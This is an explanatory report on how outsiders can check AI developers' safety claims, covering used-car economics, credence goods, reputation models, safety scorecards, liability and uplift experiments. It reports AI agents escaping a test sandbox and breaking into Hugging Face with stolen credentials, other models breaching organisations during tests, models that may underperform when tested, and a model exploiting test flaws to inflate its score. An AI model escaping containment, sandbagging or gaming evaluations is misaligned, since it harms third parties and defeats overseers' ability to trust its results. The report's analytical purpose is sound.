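# Checking AI developers' safety claims: reputation, controlled experiments and certification

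## What developers claim, and why outsiders cannot easily check it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish statements about the safety of the systems they build and release. Some appear in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its behaviour and risks, and others appear in policies that set out the company's own rules. A *safety claim* is any statement by a developer about how its system behaves, how well a safeguard works, or what the organisation does to limit risk. Customers, insurers, investors and governments rely on these claims, but the developers hold most of the evidence for them.

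Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims in three broad ways. A developer's reputation makes a claim more credible if the company would lose more from being caught in a falsehood than it gained from it. A controlled experiment tests the claim directly. The tester changes one factor, such as whether a safeguard is on, holds the rest fixed or randomises them, and compares the outcomes. In certification, an independent body examines an organisation or product and formally states that it meets a written standard.

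### Four kinds of claim

How to check a safety claim depends on what the claim is about. "The model rarely gives false medical information" is about a model's behaviour, and anyone with an account can check it by asking medical questions and counting the errors. "Our safeguards stop the model from giving dangerous biological help" is about safeguards, which usually combine training the model to refuse with separate filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Dangerous biological help means assistance that would bring someone closer to making or spreading a biological weapon. The safeguard claim will be the running example from here on because it looks simple but contains several claims.

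Developers' claims include statements about the organisation's conduct, such as "We tested the system thoroughly before release", and promises, such as "we will not sell systems that are intended to cause harm". Promises are common, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) lists six sample claims of the sort developers make, five of which are about what the company will do. The sixth is that its cloud services are secure.

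| Claim about | Example | What an outsider can test | What takes inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's behaviour | The model rarely gives false medical information | The released product, with many medical questions | Versions that only staff or selected customers use; results the developer left out |
| A safeguard | Our safeguards stop the model from giving dangerous biological help | Whether the released product refuses, and whether a persistent tester can get round the refusal | What the model does with the safeguards off; whether the filters run on every version |
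| Conduct | We tested the system thoroughly before release | Little beyond whether the published documents agree with each other | Test records, staff interviews, papers from the release decision |
| Future conduct | We will not sell systems that are intended to cause harm | The company's record on earlier promises | Plans, budgets and binding commitments |

Outsiders can check almost none of a developer's claims about its own conduct. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, use the term *Potemkin attributes* for properties that nobody can identify without insider information, such as how extensively a developer tested a system. Two companies can ship products that behave identically even if one tested for months and the other for a weekend, and examining the products will not reveal the difference. Promises about future conduct are harder still to check, because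 the conduct has not happened yet and even inside access yields only indirect evidence. Brundage and colleagues point out that an organisation's incentives are evidence about its future behaviour, so a legally binding commitment is stronger evidence than a statement of principles.

Outsiders can test the product to check claims about behaviour and safeguards, but the product is a small part of the evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments still use only public information and public products. These assessors often cannot learn the exact conditions of a developer's test, or whether the developer softened or withheld an unwelcome finding. Brundage and colleagues expect this gap in evidence to widen, because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use or offer them with fewer guardrails to chosen customers,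 and more capable models may deliberately underperform when tested.

Outsiders can get inside access, but on the developer's terms. Companies usually grant it through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether its results are published. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes outside safety testing before release as dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation, with short testing windows. One interviewee said, "you have to stay on their good side." Assessors who depend on a company's cooperation have a reason to go easy on it, and readers of the assessment can't tell whether they did.

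### The used-car problem

Economists call it *information asymmetry* when one side of a deal knows more than the other. The classic account of the damage it can do is *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which is about used cars. A car's owner learns over time whether it is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad car, but a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad cars must therefore sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, so the cars left for sale are mostly lemons.

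Akerlof's worked example shows that when buyers cannot check quality, there may be no price at which any car sells. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both sides would gain if every car changed hands. But buyers see only the price, *p*. Owners sell only the cars that are worth less to them than *p*, so the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to *p* and average *p*/2. The average car is then worth 3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than its price. At a price of 1, for instance, buyers would get cars worth 0.75 to them on average. Lowering the price makes the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, so the average falls again. Above a price of 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, which is still less than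 the price.

The market for AI has not collapsed like this. Customers buy AI systems mostly for what the systems can do, and they can see a good deal of that. Akerlof's argument applies to what they cannot see, including much of a developer's safety work. Careful testing and strong safeguards take time and money, but a developer that skimps on both can make much the same safety claims as one that does not. Brundage and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper of this *adverse selection*, in which responsible developers bear higher costs than less cautious ones that make similar claims. Akerlof's reasoning also implies that if customers judge developers by the industry average, one company's good work raises the whole industry's reputation and earns that company little.

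The analogy is loose in two ways. First, Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, whereas AI developers only partly understand the risks of their own systems. In his model, trade resumes if owners and buyers share the same estimate of each car's quality. That is little comfort for AI, because systems could then sell briskly without anyone having measured their risks. Second, the buyer of a lemon bears the loss, but the victims of a biological attack may never have used the AI system that helped the attacker, so customers' satisfaction does not show that a system is safe for others. This is why Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, frames the task as showing that a system or organisation poses no significant danger to third parties.

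### Safety as a credence quality

Buyers can discover a used car's faults after a few months of driving, but they never learn the quality of some other goods. Economists classify qualities by when the buyer can judge them. Nelson (1970) separated *search qualities*, such as the style of a dress, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, from *experience qualities*, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, which a buyer can judge only through use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence qualities*, which buyers cannot judge even after using the product.

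Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that economists now use the term in two ways. Some apply it to services such as car repair and medical care, where customers can tell whether the treatment worked but not whether it was the one the problem called for. Others apply it to qualities that are expensive to judge even after purchase, and typically assume that buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it. AI safety is a quality of this second kind, as is the dolphin-safety of tuna. People who eat tuna know how it tastes, but they will never learn from eating it whether the fishing fleet spared the dolphins.

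Ordinary use reveals little about a system's safety because severe failures are rare. Suppose one system gives a seriously harmful answer once in ten million conversations and another does so once in a hundred thousand. The second is a hundred times as dangerous. Yet about 98 in 100 people who have 2,000 conversations with it in a year will get no such answer, and their experience will match that of people who chose the safer system. Ordinary use reveals even less in the running example, because hardly any customers ask for help with a biological weapon, and anyone who asks and gets it has good reason to keep quiet.

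Users can judge some aspects of safety for themselves, so safety as a whole is not a credence quality. They notice invented facts, broken code, rude replies and refusals of harmless requests, often within minutes, and can switch to another product. Many other failures fall between these everyday ones and the catastrophic ones. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, lists price, interface and speed as things users can usually observe, and reliability and the eventual cost of errors as things they often observe only imperfectly, even after use. For example, a user may not discover a wrong figure in a long report until a year later, if at all.

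Cihon and colleagues count safety against rare or diverse threats as a credence attribute, but add that such attributes do emerge as trends over many observations. An organised third party that collects enough data can see a trend that a single user cannot. The absence of rare, severe failures is therefore a credence quality for the individual user, but for the public only until somebody pools the evidence or a disaster provides it.

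*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better labels would solve the problem, using a small experimental market for AI advice. Participants completed three tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, over ten rounds. In each round they could do the task themselves or delegate it to one of several AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". The experimenters varied the share of lemons and what participants could see about each system's quality. Quality had two parts, an accuracy score and a data-quality score that represented how well the system would generalise. One group of participants saw neither score, and another saw only accuracy.

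Without labels, participants used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned only a little over ten rounds. Showing only the accuracy score improved choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, although it helped less when most systems were lemons. Another group, who saw both scores in a market with many lemons, avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

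The experiment is decent evidence that a short, partial label can help, and that full information does not guarantee good decisions. It applies only partly to safety, because it tested accuracy, which participants could observe after use, and the experimenters supplied the scores. In the real market, the seller writes the label and can include the flattering benchmarks and leave out the rest.

### What verification means

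*Verification* is getting evidence for or against a claim without having to trust the party that makes it. The idea that AI developers should make claims that can be verified owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019 and appeared a year later. Brundage and colleagues, many of them from OpenAI, Google and other developers, began by studying trust in AI and gradually narrowed their subject to *verifiable claims*, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and arguments. Ethics principles had multiplied by then, but outsiders could not tell whether anyone followed them. The report proposes three kinds of remedies. The institutional ones are third-party audits, exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker, bounties for finding flaws, and the sharing of incident reports. The software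 ones are audit trails, tools for interpreting models, and machine-learning methods that protect private data. The hardware ones are secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and computing power for academics, who otherwise cannot test industry's claims.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" borrows its approach to checking safety claims from older industries. It argues that passengers board an aeroplane because of the technologies, laws and institutions behind airline safety, and that a manufacturer's publicity campaign has little to do with it. The approach is meant for competitors as well as the public, because a developer that cannot tell whether its rivals are taking precautions has a reason to cut its own.

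Verification in this sense is looser than *formal verification* in computer science, where the goal is mathematical proof. It also differs from three things that people often confuse with it.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) rightly argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that opacity about testing and governance makes safety claims hard to verify. Transparency, which means making information available, would not by itself verify them, because a company can publish a great deal that no one can test. Verification also doesn't require publication, since an auditor bound to secrecy can confirm a fact that never becomes public.

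An audience may trust a developer's claims more or less than the evidence warrants. Verification aims to match trust to the evidence, which will sometimes mean lowering trust.

Safety is a property of a system and its surroundings, and is distinct from verification. An unchecked system may be harmless, and an assessor may confirm beyond doubt that a model is dangerous. A true claim can also be irrelevant, for instance if a company shows that its model refuses crude requests when the real threat comes from skilled users. A test is *valid* if it supports the conclusion that people draw from it.

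The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration says in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that those who release AI systems are responsible, for as long as a system is in use, for proving that it performs as claimed. Someone independent still has to judge that proof. How much the judge relies on the company's word can vary widely, and Brundage and colleagues (2026) use this to grade audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels.

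### The running example, taken apart

Outsiders cannot verify a vague claim, however much access they have. "We will act in the interests of society" is compatible with nearly anything a company might do. "Our safeguards stop the model from giving dangerous biological help" sounds far more definite, but a tester could not begin without knowing which model it covers, whether "stop" means always or nearly always, whether the safeguards are meant to hold against a curious student or a trained biologist with a month to spare, and whether a general explanation of how viruses spread counts as "help".

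Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have a routine for this, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI. They split a top-level claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each, and spell out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. For the biological safeguard, the smaller claims would run roughly as follows:

- Without safeguards the model could give help that matters. If it could not, the safeguards would have nothing to stop and their success would mean little.
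- With safeguards on, the model withholds that help even from people who work hard to extract it.
- The safeguards cover every version in use, including any that staff or favoured customers can reach.
- Thieves cannot copy the model and run it without its filters.
- The company will keep all this in place after the next update.

One sentence about a safeguard thus contains claims about the model's behaviour, the company's conduct and the future. An outsider with an ordinary account can begin to check the claim about behaviour, but can do almost nothing to check the others. To judge whether an answer is dangerous, a tester needs hard questions and a good idea of what a correct answer looks like, and both could help an attacker. Developers already withhold details of how they think such attacks might unfold for this reason. The reason is a good one, but it means that only the company can see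 whether its own test was any good.

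## Reputation: when a false claim costs more than it gains

A developer that overstates how well its biological safeguard works can release sooner, spend less on testing and win customers who want a safe product. If someone later shows that the claim was false, the developer may lose business for years. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when that loss is large enough to keep a seller honest.

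### The repeated-sale argument

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced its promises. Buyers in their model discover a product's quality only after buying it. They then tell one another at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all its customers in the next period. Managers in the model care only about money.

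Even this perfect word of mouth does not keep firms honest in a fully competitive market. The price there equals the cost of production, so an honest firm makes no extra profit on future sales and loses nothing if its customers leave. It earns more by making the cheap version and selling it once at the high-quality price. Buyers foresee this and won't pay for quality they cannot see, so no firm supplies it. Klein and Leffler's solution is a price above cost, which gives the firm a continuing profit that it would lose if buyers stopped trusting it. Spending on assets that are worthless outside the firm, such as a brand name, also gives it something to lose.

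A simplified version of the argument fits safety claims. Suppose a false claim brings a one-off gain of *g*. With probability *p* somebody detects it, and the company then loses a profit of *r* in every later period. A discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, converts next period's money into today's. At *d* = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. The lost profits are worth *dr* + *d*²*r* + *d*³*r* and so on, which adds up to *dr*/(1 − *d*). Honesty pays when

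*g* ≤ *p* · *d* · *r* / (1 − *d*)

With a gain of 100 and a profit of 20 per period, the result depends heavily on how much the company values its future:

| Discount factor *d* | Value today of the lost profits | Detection rate needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 380 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 | 180 | 0.56 |
| 0.85 | 113 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 47 | None is high enough |

Below a discount factor of about 0.83, the company gains from the false claim even if it is certain to be caught. The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the company will still be in business next period. A developer that expects one company to win most of the market within a few years has less future profit to protect if it falls behind. Such a race also raises *g*, because releasing first may decide who wins.

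Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, studied how sellers can profit by cutting quality before buyers notice. To make this unattractive, good products have to sell at a premium. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), covers attributes that buyers may fail to notice even after purchase, with safety features as the example. The premium equals the extra cost of good quality, times the interest rate per period, divided by the chance that buyers notice the true quality in a given period. Suppose a safe product costs 20 more to make than the worst one the seller could get away with, and the interest rate is 5% per period. The premium has to be 1 if buyers always notice, and 20 if they have a one-in-twenty chance of noticing each period.

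### How well the premises fit AI

The first premise is that somebody detects the false claim. Customers detect everyday faults well enough. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that reputation can reward good firms even when customers judge quality imperfectly after use, because good firms lose fewer dissatisfied customers. But customers have almost no evidence for judging the risk of rare, severe failures. The developer may also sincerely believe in a safeguard that does not work. Fear of losing its reputation could lead that developer to test more thoroughly, or to avoid a test whose bad result might leak.

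Customers must also be willing and able to punish the developer. A business that has built its software around one model must pay to switch to another, and people who use AI through another company's app may not know whose model it runs on. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, the whole industry shares the cost of one firm's bad quality. Customers also need a better alternative, which they lack if every leading developer has weakened the same promise.

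How much developers value their future is harder to judge. Investors value the leading companies at hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect large future profits, so *r* may be very large, which supports relying on reputation. But those profits depend on staying near the front of the field, and a company that expects to lose that position by being honest has little reason to protect a reputation it will not get to use. Klein and Leffler's result also implies that developers will have less to lose if competition drives the price of AI down to its cost.

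The repeated-sale argument is weakest when the victims are not customers, because they have no subscription to cancel. Some customers will boycott a company for what it does to others, but under this argument they have no financial reason to.

Very large failures cause a different problem, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. In the example with *d* = 0.9, the company's future profits are worth 180, so it loses at most 180 whether the false claim causes 200 of harm or 200 million. Reputation also deters false claims only if there is a next period in which buyers can act on what they learned, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might not be one. Reputation therefore has to rely on smaller failures and near misses, which outsiders can learn from only if someone records them.

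### Who keeps the record

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to grade developers on safety. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, says in the index's summary that it wants the grades to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and whether it protects whistleblowers. Most of the evidence is public, with some from a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A+ to F in six areas. Each expert grades only the areas they know and decides how to weigh the indicators. The institute averages their grades.

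The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C, Meta with a D+, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on "existential safety", meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems, where the best grade was a D+.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower, covering only what companies disclose. A *foundation model* is a large, general-purpose model that others build products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to a model's effects after release. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers gathered information on the other six. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored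 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so transparency seems to have improved and then fallen sharply. Part of the swing comes from changes in method. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges, and scored companies that had not submitted reports. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it withheld both.

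The ranking is useful evidence about reputation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but have no incentive to reach the top. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. The repeated-sale argument predicts this, since business customers buy in bulk, ask detailed questions and can take a large contract elsewhere. But three companies are a small sample, and these three may simply have fewer secrets to protect.

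Critics of such scorecards have a good case, because the graders mostly see documents. A company with excellent documents and poor practices can outscore one with better practices but weaker documents. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It also cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

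Scores also partly reflect a company's relationship with its graders. The Safety Index has one indicator for answering the institute's own survey and another for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A developer could reject that call and still have excellent safeguards. Wan and colleagues likewise found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. Small gaps between scores mean little when reviewers choose their own weights, yet OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its average was 2.28 and a C+ requires 2.3.

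The timing of the summer 2026 index illustrates the critics' point. Evidence collection ended on 3 June, and OpenAI scored highest in risk assessment because of its broad testing and its work with outside testers. Five weeks later its agents broke out of a test environment. The grade wasn't necessarily wrong, because companies score well in that area for testing widely. But few readers would have guessed from it that the tests themselves were a hazard. The index is better at tracking written commitments, because the institute keeps most indicators the same between editions and can see when a company withdraws a promise.

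Incident databases record harm after it happens. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that opened in 2020, relies mostly on press reports. It can show that a type of failure recurs, but it can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many uses went well or how many failures never reached the press. Developers may be the only ones who know about an incident. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the state, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a count of confirmed attacks.

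Insiders may know things that databases don't record, including how long a test really lasted. Brundage proposes paying whistleblowers who expose false safety claims, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud. An employee might reveal, for example, that a laboratory had deceptively chosen which model to show its auditors. In the model, rewards would raise *p* for claims that no outsider can test. Brundage adds that a badly designed scheme could encourage people to leak dangerous technology, or to cause the wrongdoing they then report.

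For now, insiders take a risk when they speak out. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging the company. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that three safety employees said, after OpenAI had fired them, that they feared it was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give those evaluators "employee-like access".

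### Promises kept and broken

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to *superalignment*, its project on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Within a year both leaders of the project had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the work, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers had turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had published no schedule or running total, so outsiders could not check the pledge while it was in force. OpenAI lost some respected researchers over the episode, since researchers can punish an employer by leaving, but there was no visible harm to its sales.

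Google's late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro are a cleaner test, because anyone could see that they were missing. Google had joined other developers in promising governments that it would report publicly on the capabilities and risks of its important models. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available, in a release it called experimental, without a *model card*, a document similar to a system card. It published a short one about three weeks later and more detail after that. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promise. Detection was practically certain, yet there is no sign that Google lost customers over it, and being caught does not deter a company if nobody with money at stake acts on it.

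In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, until version 3.0. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new rules Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

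The argument may be right, and announcing a change of policy is more honest than quietly ignoring the old one. But the change weakens every later promise of the same kind, because readers now know that the company will reconsider when keeping a promise would put it at a competitive disadvantage. The model predicts this when a race lowers *d*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Safety Index reviewers' finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Anthropic still finished first in the index, and a customer who disliked its decision had no stricter large developer to move to.

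Companies sometimes keep a promise even when it loses them business. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The refusal is good evidence of the company's intentions, but it doesn't show that the limits are kept in practice. When interviewers asked about a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the system had been used, according to Future of Life Institute. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

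### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as *agents*, meaning they could take a series of actions on computers without a person approving each one. They were supposed to stay in a *sandbox*, a test environment sealed off from the internet, but over about two and a half days they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

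Hugging Face's disclosure of the break-in on 16 July, not OpenAI's monitoring, first brought the failure to light. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this on 21 July and later published technical and independent reports.

An accident does not prove that an earlier safety claim was false, but this one gave everybody reason to doubt OpenAI's claims about its testing. If reputation works quickly, OpenAI's business should have suffered. The published figures point the other way:

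| | Before the attack | After the attack | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, as an annual rate | Over $20 billion in 2025 | Over $40 billion reported in August, near $70 billion in late September | Press reports; unnamed sources for the September figure |
| Valuation | $852 billion in March | About $1.4 trillion sought in September | A reported target, not a completed deal |
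| Federal rules | No binding safety law for frontier models | A voluntary accord at the White House | Public, but without legal force |
| Action by US states | Florida's lawsuit in June | A demand for answers from 15 states in August; California's lawsuit in November | Public; no court has ruled on California's claims |

*The Business Times* published the August revenue figure in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Axios published the September figure in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about it. Reuters also cited a Bloomberg report of the valuation. The revenue figures may not be comparable, since a company can annualise a good month in more than one way.

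OpenAI did face some consequences. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August and strengthened its safeguards. In November it signed agreements with four outside evaluators, a step that ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes to political pressure. OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

The comparison does not show that the attack left OpenAI's business unharmed, because revenue might have grown even faster without the attack. Demand for AI was growing fast throughout the industry, and OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Many customers had signed contracts before the attack, and four months is a short time to replace a supplier. Some investors may even have seen the attack as evidence of how capable the models were. Comparing OpenAI with its rival Anthropic would not isolate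 the attack's effect either, because Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during tests.

The attack also can't explain all of OpenAI's legal trouble. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) dates the first state lawsuit, over harm to ChatGPT users, to 1 June, six weeks before the attack. At least eight states had sued over such harms by the time California filed. The attack is much more clearly linked to the demands that 15 states sent OpenAI in August. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* names the Hugging Face breach as the reason for them.

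### What share prices can add

Economists often measure reputational damage with an *event study*. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved on a given day without the news, usually based on how the whole market moved, and treat the difference between the actual and estimated movements as the effect of the news. The method did not suit the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time. Microsoft owned part of OpenAI, but its share price also depended on many other things.

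Google's parent, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023 after its chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in an advertisement. This is the best-known share-price reaction to an AI error, but it may have reflected fear of a competitor more than disappointment at the mistake, because Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine a day earlier. One case of this kind is not enough to show how investors treat false safety claims.

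Studies of other industries suggest that a company's reputation suffers more when it harms people it does business with. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that the fall in polluters' share value was about the size of their legal penalties, so little or none of it came from damaged reputation. False accounts deceive investors the company will need again, whereas pollution mostly harms people who do no business with it.

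If AI follows the same pattern, developers will suffer heavy reputational losses for deceiving investors and large customers, and much smaller ones for endangering strangers, who are the people the biological safeguard in the running example protects.

### Liability for false claims

A court can make a company pay even if its customers don't mind. In the model, a penalty of *F* on detection changes the condition for honesty to

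*g* ≤ *p* · [*d* · *r* / (1 − *d*) + *F*]

In the case where no detection rate was high enough to deter cheating (*d* = 0.7 and lost profits worth 47), a penalty of about 153 makes honesty more profitable than cheating if the chance of detection is one half. A legal minimum standard also helps. Shapiro's 1980 paper shows that it reduces what a seller can save by cheating, so a smaller premium is enough to keep sellers honest.

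California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is a prominent attempt to apply this to safety claims. One of its two claims is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public while knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The other claim is that the testing was a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers a community. This claim matters for third parties because it does not depend on anyone having bought the product.

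OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Even if true, that would not settle whether OpenAI's own statements were misleading. The state will have to connect particular statements to facts that OpenAI knew when it made them.

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the size of the penalty would depend on how a court counts violations. If it counted only the 80 or so reported incidents, each defendant would owe about $200,000, which is trivial for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total could reach billions of dollars. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to hand over any profits from the alleged misconduct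 and to change its practices, which could cost far more than the fines.

Liability works best against precise claims. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals AI summaries of patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures. Investigators could challenge the claim because it contained a number. Penalties for false statements therefore give developers a reason to make vague claims or none at all, unless the law also requires them to make specific ones.

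## Controlled experiments: does the system add risk, and does the safeguard remove it?

A court or a customer can hold a developer to a precise claim only after someone has measured what was claimed. For the biological safeguard, that means measuring how much the model helps people when its safeguards are off, and how much of that help remains when they are on. A high score on a biology test measures neither. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better in early 2025 than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That score could not show whether an untrained person would get further with o3 than with a search engine.

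### What a comparison adds to a score

*Uplift* is how much access to an AI system raises people's success at a task, compared with people who lack it. Measuring it requires a comparison group that does the same task without the system. Random assignment matters because volunteers who choose to work with AI may be more motivated or better at biology than those who don't. Assigning people at random spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups, including those nobody recorded. *Blinding* means hiding from graders which participants had the AI, so that a grader who expects it to help can't mark its users more generously.

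Researchers should also choose the main outcome before they see any results. Otherwise, they can measure many things and report the one that came out well. If AI makes no difference and a trial tests five separate tasks, each with the usual 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one task shows a "significant" effect is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. *Preregistration* guards against this. Researchers file a dated plan with a registry before the trial starts, and readers can compare it with what the researchers later report.

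The meaning of a measured increase in risk depends on the comparison group. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. This comparison is suitable for measuring how much AI as a whole has raised the risk, but it overstates how much one new release adds, because an attacker could use last year's models instead.

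### Matching the test to the claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three questions that a single score tends to combine, and matches each to a test. The test results depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and the chance to retry.

| Question | Suitable set-up | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
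| What can the system do at its strongest? | The best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would plausibly have | The tools, budget and cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for real use |
| How do two systems compare? | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen beforehand | The shared conditions, the cost and the known limits |
| Does the safeguard hold? | The strongest credible attack by a stated kind of attacker | The safeguard settings, the method of attack and the effort allowed |

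Testing models with a shared harness makes a comparison fair, but it may hide an ability that one model shows only with better tools. Results can also depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort put into drawing out a model's strongest performance. In one set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, models attacked simulated computer networks. Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the final score was a lower limit on what the models could do.

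Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Its reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the test. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but most of this guidance would make its own claims harder to support. For instance, a developer could not test a safeguard with a few crude requests and then claim that it stops experts. OpenAI acknowledges that the guidance leaves out the large subject of how to test whether a model tends to pursue aims its developer did not intend. The guidance also assumes that evaluators can switch off safeguards and read the model's intermediate reasoning, which they can do only if the developer lets them.

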